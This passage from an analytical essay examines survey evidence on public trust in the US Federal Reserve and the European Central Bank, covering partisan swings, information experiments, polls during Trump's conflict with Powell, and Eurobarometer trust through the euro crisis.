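The chair's politics can't explain the swings. Trump appointed Jerome Powell and Biden reappointed him. Powell had the same job and legal protection throughout, yet Republicans had the most confidence in him under Trump and Democrats under Biden. General optimism about finance doesn't explain much either. The University of Michigan's consumer survey asked people whether they had more or less confidence in the Fed than five years earlier, and asked the same about insurers, brokers and credit unions. Adjusting for the answers about these firms reduced the effect of sharing the president's party on confidence in the Fed by less than a fifth.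 People may feel better about every public body when their own side governs, which this adjustment would miss.

A simpler explanation is that most people don't think about the Fed when they think about the economy. In a January 2025 survey, Binder and colleagues asked the 2,725 people who thought the election result would change inflation why they thought so. Only 3 per cent of those who expected higher inflation, and 5 per cent of those who expected lower, mentioned interest rates, Powell or the Fed, although they had just been asked about the Fed. Tariffs came up far more often among those who expected higher inflation, and many people named Trump without naming a policy. If voters hold the president responsible for prices, that would help explain why they judge the Fed chair by how they feel about the president. Legal insulation can't do much to raise trust in the Fed if people don't notice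 it, however well the law is written.

The partisan gap has also widened. Supporters of the president's party were 16 points above opposition supporters up to 2008, 20 points above from 2009 to 2019 and 31 points above from 2020 to 2023. Opposition supporters had previously been above independents, but in the last period they were 6 points below them. Three of the four April surveys in that period took place under Biden, so this was mostly a fall among Republicans, during the worst inflation in decades.

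### The pattern breaks in January 2025

Trump's return to office should have raised Republicans' trust in the Fed above Democrats' again. Binder and colleagues cite an April 2024 survey in which Republicans said they would trust the Fed more if Trump won, and Democrats said they would trust it less.

Democrats still trusted the Fed more than Republicans did just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Binder and colleagues surveyed 3,145 people through Prolific, about half of them on 15 January, five days before the inauguration, and the rest on 25 January. Participants rated their trust in the Fed's ability to stabilise inflation from 0 to 10. Among those given no extra information, Democrats averaged 4.4 before the inauguration and 5.1 after it, Republicans 4.1 and 4.7, and independents 3.6 and 4.0. The Democrats' small lead in this group, a fifth of the sample, could be due to chance,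 but their lead in the full sample is too large for that. In the Gallup data, trust had been about 0.6 standard deviations higher in the president's party than in the opposition, whereas in January 2025 it was about 0.3 lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

Binder and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a change of president no longer restored Republicans' trust in the Fed. Republicans may have kept blaming the Fed for the inflation that began in 2021. They rated its handling of inflation 3.3 out of 10, while Democrats rated it 4.6. Or the pandemic may have left Republicans more suspicious of experts in general, whoever is president.

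The survey may also have come too early to show a change in views of the Fed, since Trump had been in office for less than a week and Gallup does its surveys three months after an inauguration. But Republicans had already changed their minds about prices. They expected slight deflation over the next year, while Democrats expected inflation of 6 per cent. People who revised their views of inflation so fast could presumably have revised their views of the Fed too, so timing is at best part of the explanation. The question and sample differ from Gallup's, which rules out a precise comparison, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

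Trump's hostility to Powell is another possible explanation. Supporters of earlier presidents could treat the Fed as part of a government they liked, which is harder when the president calls its chair an enemy. The evidence is mixed. Trump had already attacked Powell on Twitter in 2019, and Binder and colleagues found no sign in either survey that Republican confidence fell relative to Democratic confidence afterwards. If the hostility matters, it may have taken years of repetition, or inflation that seemed to prove Trump right, to have an effect.

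### Whose side the Fed seems to be on

*Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public* (Kuang, Weber and Xie, 2025) provides the fullest measure of how independent Americans believe the Fed is. Around the day of Trump's inauguration, 5,532 survey participants rated five statements from 1 to 5: that the law strongly protects the Fed from political interference, that it sets interest rates without officials' approval, that its leaders are chosen for expertise rather than loyalty, that it controls its own budget, and that it would not tolerate higher inflation to shrink the government's debt.

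Democrats and Republicans gave fairly similar answers. Answers differed much more by whether people thought the Fed favoured their own party, the opposing party or neither. About 57 per cent thought it was neutral, 31 per cent thought it leaned towards the party they opposed, and 12 per cent thought it leaned towards their own. Compared with people who thought it was neutral, those who thought it leaned towards the opposing party rated its legal protection 0.86 standard deviations lower, and their trust in its ability to manage inflation and unemployment was 0.88 standard deviations lower. Among those who thought it leaned towards their own party, trust in its ability was 0.32 standard deviations higher.

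That last group trusted the Fed more than people who thought it neutral, but gave it lower marks for setting rates without approval and for controlling its own budget. The lower marks came from Republicans. Kuang and colleagues suggest that these people expected Trump to pull the Fed closer to the administration, and perhaps didn't mind. This complicates the case for insulation, because the argument from impartiality assumes that people value a neutral agency, and some evidently prefer one that favours them.

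Still, there were far fewer of them than of people who thought the Fed belonged to their opponents, and suspicion went with a larger difference in trust than favouritism did. Suppose the differences in trust were wholly due to where people placed the Fed. Then average trust in January 2025 was

0.12 × 0.32 − 0.31 × 0.88 = −0.23

standard deviations relative to a public in which everyone thought the Fed neutral. Convincing people of its neutrality would cost it some admirers and gain it more trust overall. The supposition is generous, however, because cause can run the other way. A person who is angry about mortgage rates may decide that the Fed must be working for the other side.

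The survey also bears on the credible commitment argument. Among people who trusted the Fed equally and had similar politics, each extra point on the five-point independence scale was associated with expected inflation about 0.13 percentage points lower for the coming year and 0.18 points lower five years ahead. The direction matches the theory's prediction, but the difference is tiny compared with the average forecast of 6.6 per cent for the coming year. The theory concerns the firms and unions that set wages and prices, so a weak result among ordinary households doesn't refute it.

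### Telling people how the Fed works

Both teams ran experiments to find out whether information changes these beliefs. Their headline results seem to conflict.

Two of the messages Binder and colleagues tested were about appointments. Both explained that the president nominates Fed governors and that a majority of the Senate must approve them. One added that Trump had appointed the current chair and Biden had reappointed him, which the researchers thought might reassure people. The other added that Senate votes on recent nominees had become more partisan. Participants then rated their trust in the Fed and its independence from political interference.

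The message about Trump and Biden had no detectable effect on trust. The estimate is 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11, which rules out a large gain but only narrowly excludes one as large as Feinstein found for insulated experts. The message lowered perceived independence by 0.12. The message about partisan votes lowered trust by 0.15 and perceived independence by 0.28. Democrats accounted for most of the fall in perceived independence after both messages. Biden's reappointment of Powell was meant to reassure people, but Democrats may have noticed mainly that Trump had first chosen him.

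Kuang and colleagues tested three messages, framed as communications from the Fed. The first began with the same facts about nomination and confirmation, then explained that governors serve 14-year terms, which span several presidencies and help to insulate them from short-term political pressure, and that the committee setting interest rates includes both Republicans and Democrats. The second described full employment and stable prices as non-partisan goals that benefit all Americans. The third described how the Fed raised interest rates quickly and inflation fell from 9 per cent to about 3. Everyone, including a control group that read no message, then read a short article based on the Fed's latest policy statement.

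A week later, 4,006 of the participants answered the questions about the Fed again. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the messages increased trust, but the effects differ by message and kind of trust. The table gives the percentages that their published estimates imply. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

| A week later, share who | No message | Long terms and mixed parties | Non-partisan goals | Record on inflation |
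|---|---|---|---|---|
| thought the Fed politically neutral | 54 | 60* | 59* | 57 |
| trusted its ability more than before | 28 | 30 | 29 | 27 |
| trusted it more than before to care about all Americans | 42 | 47* | 47* | 43 |
| rated it more independent than before | 48 | 50 | 54* | 48 |

In the first message, which tests insulation, people read explicitly that long terms insulate governors from political pressure. This made them about 6 points more likely to see the Fed as neutral and about 5 points more likely to have gained trust in its concern for all Americans. It had no detectable effect on trust in the Fed's ability and, more surprisingly, did not detectably raise the Fed's scores for independence. The message about goals did raise those scores, although it did not mention the legal structure. Perhaps people who read that an agency serves everyone infer that no party controls it.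 If so, perceived independence depends more on whom an agency seems to serve than on what the statute provides.

The gain in trust is less certain than the table may suggest. The researchers counted how many people gave a higher score than a week before, however slight the rise, and did not subtract those who gave a lower one. A message that pleased some readers and annoyed others could therefore raise this share without changing average trust. In the control group, 42 per cent of people reported more trust in the Fed's concern for Americans, so the measure picks up a lot of ordinary fluctuation. The result for the first message would also occur by chance about one time in 27, and it is one of twelve comparisons. Five of the twelve are significant, where chance alone would produce about one, so the messages almost certainly had some effect, but it is less clear which message had which effect.

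The results of the two experiments are more consistent than they first appear. Binder and colleagues asked only about trust in the Fed's ability to stabilise inflation. Kuang and colleagues asked a similar question, and their message about long terms had no detectable effect on the answers either. Neither team found that describing the Fed's structure persuades people that it is competent, and a 14-year term is not evidence of skill. The gain in trust that Kuang and colleagues found was on a question about the Fed's good intentions, which Binder and colleagues did not ask.

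The results on perceived independence do differ, and the wording of the messages offers a good explanation. Readers of the message about Trump and Biden learned how politicians get their people onto the board, but not what limits them afterwards. Someone who had vaguely assumed that the Fed ran itself could sensibly conclude that it was less independent than it had seemed. The message about long terms also mentioned political appointments, but it included the rules that offset them and named no president, so its effects on perceived independence may have roughly cancelled out. Timing may also matter. Binder and colleagues asked their questions straight after the message, while Kuang and colleagues waited a week, by which time a first reaction could have faded.

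An experiment would separate these explanations if it told everyone about nomination but only some people about terms and dismissal. The evidence so far suggests that explaining insulation can make an agency look somewhat fairer if the explanation covers the protections as well as the appointments.

Immediately after reading the message about the Fed's record on inflation, people found the Fed's article more reliable than the control group did. They also gave about a quarter less weight to their own earlier guess when they revised their five-year inflation forecasts. A week later, they trusted the Fed no more than the control group did. Reading about a good record apparently made people readier to believe what the Fed told them about the economy, but it didn't make them think better of the Fed. The theory of central banking also distinguishes credibility from trust in this way.

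### Support for independence when the president is the alternative

The 2024 experiment by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, which measured support for the Fed's independence rather than trust in the Fed, shows how much that support depends on which president people have in mind. In August, two weeks after Biden left the race, the researchers gave 1,500 people a fairly long explanation of interest rates and the Fed's independence, including the staggered terms of its officials and the difficulty of removing them. They then asked whether that independence should increase or decrease. Nearly half wanted no change, about 30 per cent wanted less and under 20 per cent wanted more, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

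Telling people that the president would probably gain any power the Fed lost raised their support for its independence by 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers stress a larger figure, about 0.4, which adjusts for attention by estimating the effect on readers who could later recall who would gain power. A quarter could not, and the adjustment assumes that the message had no influence on them. That assumption may be too strict, since people can forget a fact and keep the opinion it gave them.

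The response was stronger when the likely president came from the other party. Support for the Fed's independence was 0.44 standard deviations higher among party supporters who read that their opponents were ahead than among people who read nothing about the president or the election. It was 0.15 standard deviations higher among those who read that their own candidate was ahead. Even people who expected to win therefore tended to prefer the Fed's independence to giving their own president more power, although the estimate for Democrats alone was not statistically significant.

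The researchers questioned 1,022 of the participants again after the election. Many Democrats who had been content with the Fed's level of independence in August now wanted more, and many Republicans who had been content wanted less. Other events in those months could have contributed, but it is hard to think of one besides the election that would push the two parties in opposite directions.

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain how people responded to the message about the president. Before reading it, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers about whether higher or lower interest rates would be better for them personally, and people who wanted high rates responded much as those who wanted low rates did. People who trusted the Fed more were only slightly more likely to support its independence, so a government would learn little from a poll on trust about whether it could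 safely curb its central bank.

### Polls during Trump's dispute with the Fed

Trump demanded lower interest rates soon after returning to office and tried to fire Lisa Cook in August 2025. By January 2026, the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into Powell. The ideal evidence of how these events affected trust in the Fed would be a poll question asked in the same words before and after them.

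The available polls fall short of that. Gallup found that 43 per cent of people had confidence in Powell as Fed chair in 2022 and 36 per cent in 2023, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Gallup*. Confidence was therefore low well before the pressure of 2025, and it had fallen during a period of high inflation and no unusual interference. In December 2025 Gallup measured job approval for 13 political, economic and judicial figures, and Powell ranked first with 44 per cent, as Newser's *The Public Figure With Highest Approval May Be a Surprise* (2025) reports. Approval and confidence are different questions, so the figures don't prove that Powell gained 8 points. But he probably would not have ranked first, even among unpopular figures, if the public had turned against the Fed.

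Experiments also give little sign of a direct effect. Binder and colleagues told two groups that the press expected Trump to try to replace Powell, and also told one of them that Powell had said he would refuse to resign. Neither message detectably changed trust or perceived independence. But some participants had probably heard the story already, and a rumour is much milder pressure than a criminal investigation.

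Opinion during the investigation was sharply partisan. When YouGov (2026) asked whom people trusted more to set interest rates, 44 per cent chose Powell and 18 per cent chose Trump. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,722 adult citizens from 16 to 19 January, with a margin of error of 3.2 points.

| | Trust Powell more | Trust Trump more |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 76% | 1% |
| Republicans | 17% | 40% |
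| Republicans who support MAGA | 7% | 55% |
| Other Republicans | 37% | 20% |
| All adults | 44% | 18% |

The figures compare two people and don't measure trust in either. They show a split within the Republican party as well as between the parties, because Republicans outside Trump's MAGA movement preferred Powell by 17 points. Most Republicans approved of the criminal investigation and most Democrats disapproved. Among the public as a whole, 32 per cent approved and 38 per cent disapproved.

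By then the parties also disagreed about interest rates. In YouGov's poll, 65 per cent of Republicans wanted the Fed to lower them, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats. DiGiuseppe and colleagues had found almost no such difference in August 2024, although they asked what would be best for the respondent personally. Perhaps Republicans adopted Trump's view that rates were too high. People who wanted lower rates split about evenly between Powell and Trump, while those who wanted rates to stay the same or rise chose Powell by 73 per cent to 8. A single poll can't show whether wanting lower rates turned people against Powell or loyalty to Trump produced both opinions.

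The most plausible reading is that presidential pressure changed who trusted the Fed more than it reduced trust overall, because it gave the president's opponents a new reason to side with the Fed and his supporters a new reason to doubt it. This may also be why the parliamentary attack on EFSA lowered its legitimacy while Trump's attacks did no obvious damage to the Fed's overall standing. Slovaks and Finns read about a little-known agency in conflict with an unnamed parliamentary majority, whereas nearly every American had an opinion of Trump. The partisan shift remains a conjecture, because no poll here tracks Democrats' and Republicans' trust in the Fed with the same question through 2025.

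In a January 2026 survey of 1,003 adults by the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), 76 per cent said the Fed should be independent of political control, and 24 per cent wanted the president to have more influence. On the attempt to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook, 64 per cent thought the Supreme Court should rule that the president cannot remove governors, including 92 per cent of Democrats, 68 per cent of independents and 35 per cent of Republicans.

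Among people who wanted an independent Fed, 22 per cent would also have let the president remove its governors. This group makes up about 17 per cent of all adults and nearly half of those who favoured the removal power. Some may have been thinking of dismissal for misconduct, since Trump had accused Cook of fraud. Others may approve of independence in general without connecting it to the rule that does most to protect it. In either case, the three-quarters support for "independence" overstates support for the legal protection against removal.

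In May 2026, the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, as Powell's successor in a party-line vote (Roytburg, 2026, *Kevin Warsh confirmed as Fed chair in party-line vote*). The experiment by Binder and colleagues suggests that such votes lower trust, since just reading about partisan confirmations did so. Trump also now has less room to blame the Fed. Powell was a convenient target for complaints about mortgage rates and growth, but Trump chose Warsh himself, as Reuters' *Trump and Warsh’s fates are now tied, for better or worse* points out. If the pattern of 2001 to 2023 returns, Republicans should now regain confidence in the Fed and Democrats lose it.

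The latest poll here from Warsh's time as chair, the Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law School Supreme Court Poll July 22* (2026), measured support for insulation. In late July 2026, a month after *Trump v. Cook*, 70 per cent of adults favoured the ruling that kept Trump from removing a Fed governor. The same people split almost evenly on *Trump v. Slaughter*, with 49 per cent in favour of letting presidents remove members of other regulatory agencies without cause and 51 per cent against. Support for protecting the Fed governor was 64 per cent in January, but the rise may not be a real change, because January's question asked how the Court should rule and July's asked about a decision already made.

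Much of the 21-point gap between the two rulings could come from the wording of the questions. The question about the Fed named President Trump, whose performance 60 per cent of the sample disapproved of, while the question about other agencies referred only to "the president". The gap might also mean that Americans see the Fed as a special case, as the Supreme Court did. In addition, 37 per cent had heard nothing about the second ruling. Because opinion on the Fed depends so strongly on which president people have in mind, the *Slaughter* question may be the better guide to what Americans think of insulation as a general rule, and on that question they are evenly divided.

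## Opinion polls on the European Central Bank since 1999

Few Americans seem to think about the Federal Reserve when they think about prices, so polls on the Fed are weak evidence of how people react when an insulated agency visibly decides who gains and who loses. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, is a better case. During the euro crisis of the early 2010s, its decisions affected whether governments could borrow, whether banks could open and what savers earned, and politicians fought over them in public. Trust in the ECB fell sharply, as the argument from lost control predicts, but any theory in which people lose trust in all public bodies when the economy does badly predicts the same.

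The ECB is also better insulated than the Fed. Congress can amend the Fed's charter by ordinary law, whereas the ECB's independence rests on a treaty that EU governments can change only if they all agree. Rehm and Ulrich (2025), in *The End Justifies the Means?*, describe the ECB as the most independent institution in the EU. The data are unusually good because the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, has asked people since 1999 whether they tend to trust the ECB or tend not to.

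### Who gained and who lost

From 2010 investors doubted that Greece, and then several other countries, could repay their debts, so they demanded higher interest, which made repayment harder. The ECB began to buy the bonds of the most indebted governments, which raised the bonds' price and so lowered the interest those governments had to pay. It also gave banks very cheap long-term loans, and in 2015 it started buying government bonds from the whole euro area on a much larger scale. By 2023, according to Rehm and Ulrich, these measures had added about €4 trillion to its balance sheet.

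The ECB also joined the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the "troika", which negotiated the conditions of rescue loans and checked that governments met them. The conditions included cuts to pensions and public pay, higher taxes and changes to labour law. This work went far beyond setting interest rates and involved the ECB in choices that parliaments normally make.

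The starkest decision came in June 2015, when the ECB refused to raise its cap on emergency lending to Greek banks. Banks that run short of cash can borrow from their national central bank, but the ECB can cap the amount. The Greek government had called a referendum on its creditors' terms, and people were rushing to withdraw their savings. After the ECB's refusal, the government had to close the banks for three weeks and limit withdrawals to €60 a day. Greeks voted against the terms, but their government accepted a similar programme soon afterwards.

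These decisions hurt different groups in different countries. LSE (2020) describes heavy criticism of the ECB in several countries for its role in the troika, austerity and bank rescues, while the debate in Germany focused on harm to savers and pensioners. Many Germans also feared that they would have to pay other countries' debts. Axel Weber, the head of Germany's central bank, resigned over the first bond purchases, and his successor called them "tantamount to financing governments by printing banknotes". The fear of losses had some basis, since Rehm and Ulrich cite a forecast that the ECB's purchases would cost €700 billion over a decade, mostly to taxpayers in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands. But the purchases also helped to hold the euro together, which presumably had some benefit for German savers.

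### The fall and the recovery

Eurobarometer figures can look more or less dramatic depending on how researchers treat people who answer "don't know". If d per cent give no opinion and net trust is n, the share of the whole public that trusts the ECB is

(100 − d + n) / 2

Before the crisis, net trust in the ECB (the share of people who trust it minus the share who do not) averaged +25 in the first twelve countries to adopt the euro, so at least 62 per cent of the people with an opinion trusted it. By November 2014 net trust was −20, so fewer than 40 per cent of the public trusted the ECB, or about a third if 15 per cent had no opinion. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), the latest survey, found in March and April 2026 that 53 per cent of people in the euro area trusted the ECB and 37 per cent did not.

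The table shows net trust through the crisis. Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain borrowed from European rescue funds, and the other eight countries helped finance those funds. The 2026 figures for the three groups are rough averages, weighted by population.

| Net trust in the ECB | Spring 2008 | November 2012 | November 2014 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First twelve euro countries | +29 | −16 | −20 | +16 |
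| Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain | +34 | −50 | −42 | +5 |
| The other eight | +27 | −7 | −13 | +20 |
| Spain | +40 | −58 | −48 | −1 |
| Greece | +1 | −64 | −54 | −42 |

Trust fell almost everywhere, but much further in the borrowing countries than in the others. Trust in the two groups had moved closely together until May 2010, when the debt crisis intensified. After November 2012, it recovered slightly in the borrowing countries but kept falling in the others, where interest on savings was close to zero by 2014.

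The recovery has been just as uneven. Portugal had a troika programme from 2011 to 2014, yet its net trust in the ECB is now +66, more than twice Germany's +29. Ireland, which also had a programme, is at +36. The collapse looks permanent only in Greece. Harsh distributive decisions may do lasting damage to trust in an insulated body, but evidently not in every country that suffers from them.

### How much the economy explains

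Ehrmann, Soudan and Stracca (2013) offered an early explanation in *Explaining European Union Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank in Normal and Crisis Times*. They attributed the fall in trust to the worsening economy, a general loss of trust in European institutions, and the troubles of commercial banks, with which the public associated the ECB. None of these causes has much to do with insulation from politics. An institution with "bank" in its name would probably have lost trust in a banking crisis whatever its legal status.

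Roth, Gros and Nowak-Lehmann (2014), in *Crisis and Citizens’ Trust in the European Central Bank*, estimated the effect of unemployment on trust in the ECB. They used 305 observations from the first twelve euro countries between 1999 and 2012, and compared each country with itself over time so that permanent differences between countries could not affect the result. They also controlled for inflation and growth. They found no significant relationship between unemployment and trust before the crisis, but from late 2008 each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with a fall of 5.5 points in net trust.

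Multiplying this coefficient by the rise in unemployment shows how much of the fall it could account for.

| Spring 2008 to November 2012 | Rise in unemployment (points) | Fall in net trust at 5.5 per point | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 16.6 | 91 | 98 |
| Greece | 17.5 | 96 | 65 |
| Ireland | 10.0 | 55 | 67 |
| Portugal | 7.5 | 41 | 52 |

The match is good for three of the four countries. Net trust fell by less in Greece, but it began at only +1 there, so a fall of 96 points would have required almost every Greek to distrust the ECB. However, the match is not an independent test of the coefficient, because these four countries largely produced it. When Roth and colleagues removed Spain and Ireland, the coefficient shrank to 2.9 and was no longer statistically significant. It also depends on the period, since the relationship was weak until 2011.

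Unemployment is a harder explanation to apply to the other eight countries, where net trust fell by 34 points between 2008 and 2012. If net trust falls 5.5 points for each one-point rise in unemployment, unemployment would have had to rise by about 6 points, but in Germany, the largest of the eight, it fell. Something besides unemployment must have lowered trust in the ECB in the countries that lent the money.

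Rehm and Ulrich tested more explanations over a longer period, using 50 Eurobarometer surveys from 1999 to 2023, and again compared each country with itself. They measured the percentage who trust the ECB among people with an opinion. The table shows how much that percentage changes with a one-point rise in each factor, before and after Rehm and Ulrich added trust in the European Parliament and the Commission. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

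| A one-point rise in | Economic factors only | With trust in other EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of inflation from 2 per cent | −1.03* | −0.02 |
| Unemployment rate | −1.39* | +0.19 |
| Government debt, as a percentage of GDP | −0.30* | +0.05 |
| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | +1.51 | +0.72 |
| Trust in the European Parliament and Commission | not included | +1.05* |
| Share of variation over time explained | 62% | 89% |

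A severe crisis raises unemployment by roughly 10 points and government debt by roughly 40 per cent of GDP. By the estimates in the first column, that would lower trust by 13.9 + 12 = 25.9 points. Inflation matters much less. In 2022 it averaged about 8 per cent in the euro area, 6 points above target, which would lower trust by only about 6 points. This is odd, because the ECB's main legal duty is to keep prices stable. The unemployment effect is smaller than the one Roth and colleagues found, partly because theirs is measured in net trust. A one-point change in trust corresponds to a change of about two points in net trust, because a person who switches from trust to distrust reduces one share and increases the other.

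Rehm and Ulrich conclude that national economic performance, rather than the ECB's disputed bond buying, explains trust in the bank. The claim about economic performance is well supported, at least for the years since 2008. Before then, neither unemployment nor debt predicted trust, perhaps because people pay little attention to the economy until it goes wrong.

The second half is less secure, because Rehm and Ulrich measured inflation and the interest rates on government bonds, which the bond purchases were supposed to influence, rather than the purchases themselves. These variables would not capture the distrust of a German who believed that the ECB had no right to buy Italian bonds, whatever the effect on inflation or interest rates. The results do hint that such people exist. When Rehm and Ulrich looked at trust in the three EU institutions together, lower bond rates went with slightly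 lower trust, and they suggest that citizens of thrifty countries may have disliked the policy that produced those rates. However, the effect disappears when the period is split.

Bond buying doesn't seem to destroy trust in the ECB by itself. Average trust began to recover around 2014, shortly before the largest purchases started, and rose further during the pandemic, when the ECB again bought huge quantities of bonds. People may have tolerated the pandemic purchases because every country needed help this time.

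The second column of the table shows how little people distinguish between EU institutions. Once trust in the Parliament and the Commission is known, the economy does not help predict trust in the ECB. Trust in the ECB largely follows trust in "Brussels", just as trust in the Fed long followed the president's party. Many people may have no separate opinion of the ECB. In the EU countries outside the euro, 22 per cent had not heard of it in spring 2026, but only 11 per cent declined to say whether they trusted it.

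The second column doesn't rule out an effect of the crisis decisions, though, because the Commission was also in the troika. If Greeks resented the loan conditions and blamed both institutions, controlling for trust in the Commission would remove the resentment that the analysis was meant to measure.

Treating the economy and distributive choices as rival explanations raises a similar problem, because some of the unemployment resulted from decisions that the ECB made or helped to impose. It raised interest rates twice in 2011, when more than a fifth of the Spanish workforce was unemployed, and the troika's spending cuts also put people out of work. A Spaniard who lost work and then lost trust in the ECB may have been reacting to the economy, to the ECB's choices or to both, and a regression on national averages cannot distinguish these possibilities.

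### What happened to elected bodies

Comparing the ECB with elected institutions is a better test. If insulation caused the collapse in trust, the ECB should have lost more trust than parliaments in the same countries over the same years. If voters were just angry about the economy, parliaments should have lost as much. The next table shows the change in net trust from spring 2008 to November 2014.

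| | ECB | National parliament | European Parliament | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | −88 | −94 | −77 | −74 |
| Greece | −55 | −69 | −54 | −62 |
| Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain | −76 | −79 | −61 | −67 |
| The other eight | −40 | +1 | −22 | −22 |

In Spain, net trust in the ECB fell from +40 to −48, while net trust in the national parliament fell 6 points further, from +20 to −74. Only a tenth of Spaniards still trusted their parliament by then. In Greece, parliament lost 14 points more than the ECB. Trust fell more steeply for these two parliaments than for any other national parliament among the twelve countries. Voters could remove their governments, as Greeks did in 2009 and Spaniards in 2011, but this power did not protect trust in elected politicians. This counts against the argument from lost control, at least in the countries where the ECB's choices hurt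 most.

In Germany, by contrast, average net trust in the national parliament was 10 points higher after September 2008 than before, while net trust in the European Parliament was 18 points lower, a relative loss of 28 points. Roth and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2012 the ECB lost more trust than either the Commission or the European Parliament in all twelve countries. The periods don't quite match, but the ECB probably lost more than 28 points relative to the German parliament.

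On the face of it, then, Spain counts against the claim that insulation costs trust and Germany counts in favour. But the European Parliament is elected too, and Germans also turned against that. For the eight lending countries together, the gap between the ECB and national parliaments can be split into two parts:

41 = 23 + 18

Trust in the ECB fell 41 points relative to trust in national parliaments, and trust in the European Parliament fell 23 points relative to them. Insulation can't explain those 23 points, because the European Parliament has been elected since 1979. More likely, people blamed Europe and sided with their own politicians. The ECB lost 18 points more than the European Parliament overall, and 15 points more in the four borrowing countries.

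The ECB lost 15 to 18 points more than the European Parliament in both groups of countries, which is the best evidence in these polls that being unelected reduced trust in it. This extra loss is a fifth of the ECB's total loss in the borrowing countries and almost half in the others. But the two institutions differ in more than their insulation from politics. The ECB is also a bank, had far more power over the crisis and, unlike the Parliament, sat in the troika. Any of these differences could explain the whole extra loss. The Parliament may also have escaped blame mainly because people knew little about what it did.

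The figures for national parliaments probably do not overstate their losses of trust. Net trust in the Spanish parliament was already at −74 and could not fall much further, so the comparison if anything understates its loss.

By 2026 the gap in trust between the ECB and the European Parliament had nearly disappeared. In the euro area 54 per cent of people trusted the European Parliament, 53 per cent the ECB and 50 per cent the Commission. Only 23 per cent trusted political parties. A year earlier, only 36 per cent of Europeans trusted their national government, as Lo Nostro reported for Reuters. In Greece, where trust in the ECB has never recovered, 26 per cent trust it and 11 per cent political parties.

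### The case for resentment

National averages may hide a good deal of resentment at distributive choices, because different groups lost out in different countries. Some Greek pensioners objected that the ECB had helped to cut pensions, while some German pensioners objected that it had cut the income from savings to help Greece. Both groups distrusted the ECB, but no single economic variable would pick up both complaints. Unemployment would reflect only the Greek one, which fits the results of Roth and colleagues. Trust also fell in the lending countries although their economies did comparatively well, so economic performance alone doesn't explain the decline there.

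Support for the euro stayed fairly stable while trust in the ECB fell, which suggests that people did not turn against the ECB because the monetary union was failing. *The diverging effect of austerity policies on trust* (2026) analyses Eurobarometer surveys from nineteen euro countries between 1999 and 2023 and links part of this divergence to the austerity policies that began in 2010. Its explanation is that the troika made the ECB political, while the euro remained an everyday object that nobody argued about. The comparison is useful because the same people, in the same economy, judged two parts of the same project differently. However, people might support the euro without trusting anybody, because they fear what would follow without it.

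Evidence on individuals supports the same conclusion. Drakos, Kallandranis and Karidis (2018) found that trust in institutions fell substantially in countries with credit downgrades and adjustment programmes, but they could not tell whom people held responsible. *How does fiscal austerity affect trust in the European Union?* examines this with surveys from 27 EU countries between 2013 and 2015. Austerity lowered trust in the EU only among people who held the EU responsible for it. If general gloom had been the cause, trust should have fallen among everyone in a country under austerity, whoever they blamed. But blame and distrust can be hard to separate, because people who already disliked the EU would be quick to hold it responsible.

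In spring 2026, 42 per cent of Greeks trusted the European Parliament, but only 28 per cent trusted the Commission and 26 per cent the ECB, both of which, unlike the Parliament, sat in the troika. This is weak evidence that Greeks still hold the loan conditions and the bank closures of 2015 against them, because the ECB already trailed the Parliament in Greece before either happened. The difference in net trust was 20 points in spring 2008, 21 in November 2014, 23 in autumn 2025 and 31 in spring 2026. The recent widening comes from a single survey.

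The feeling of having no say also does not seem to be enough to produce distrust. Only 26 per cent of Greeks and 22 per cent of Estonians agreed in 2026 that their voice counts in the EU, yet net trust in the ECB was −42 in Greece and +25 in Estonia. The original argument may still hold in a weaker form, in which people mind a lack of control only when those in control have harmed them.

The resentment account therefore explains some things that the economy does not, above all the fall in trust in the lending countries. The Greek complaint fits well with the argument that insulation lowers trust by taking control away from voters, because officials whom Greeks had not elected and could not dismiss helped decide how large Greek pensions should be.

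In Germany, Weber and his successor accused the ECB of doing what indebted governments wanted, which the treaty forbids. This is nearly the opposite of complaining that the ECB is too free from politicians. Under the theory of credible commitment, a central bank should lose trust when people think it has abandoned its commitment in order to help governments, and many Germans thought the ECB had. They may have distrusted it because it seemed less independent than before. If so, more insulation would have raised trust in the ECB in Germany and lowered it in Greece, and neither effect would show in the euro-area average.

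Researchers could test this with a survey experiment. They would tell randomly chosen people how a central bank's policies affected savers, homeowners or the unemployed, and tell some of them that elected politicians had approved the policies. The argument from lost control would gain support if people hurt by the policies minded less when politicians had approved them, and the theory of commitment would gain support if Germans minded more. Eurobarometer questions about trust cannot distinguish these reactions, because both count as "tend not to trust".

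### Why these polls cannot isolate insulation

As with the Fed, the ECB's formal independence did not change while pollsters were measuring trust. Suppose that trust in country i at time t is

Tᵢₜ = aᵢ + bI + cEᵢₜ

where aᵢ is the country's usual level of trust, I is the ECB's formal independence, Eᵢₜ is the state of the economy, and b and c are the effects that researchers want to know. They can estimate c, because the economy varies. But I had the same value in every country and every survey from 1999 to 2026. The term bI adds the same amount to every observation, so the data look identical whether b is large, small, positive or negative. More surveys would not help.

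The ECB's formal independence cannot by itself have caused either the fall or the recovery in trust, because the treaty provisions were the same when net trust was +29, −20 and +16. Independence might still have changed how people reacted to the crisis. Greeks might have forgiven a central bank that answered to a minister, or trusted it even less. Testing this would require a less insulated central bank that went through the same crisis in the same country.

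The ECB's independence in practice may well have varied. Joining the troika brought it into negotiations with governments, and buying their bonds made it harder to separate from their finances. Some economists saw this as a loss of independence and others as a bold use of it. Roth and colleagues take the second view, and suggest that independence let the ECB keep supporting the bond market despite strong opposition. Because experts disagree about whether the ECB became more or less independent in practice, there is no agreed measure of its independence over time to compare with trust.

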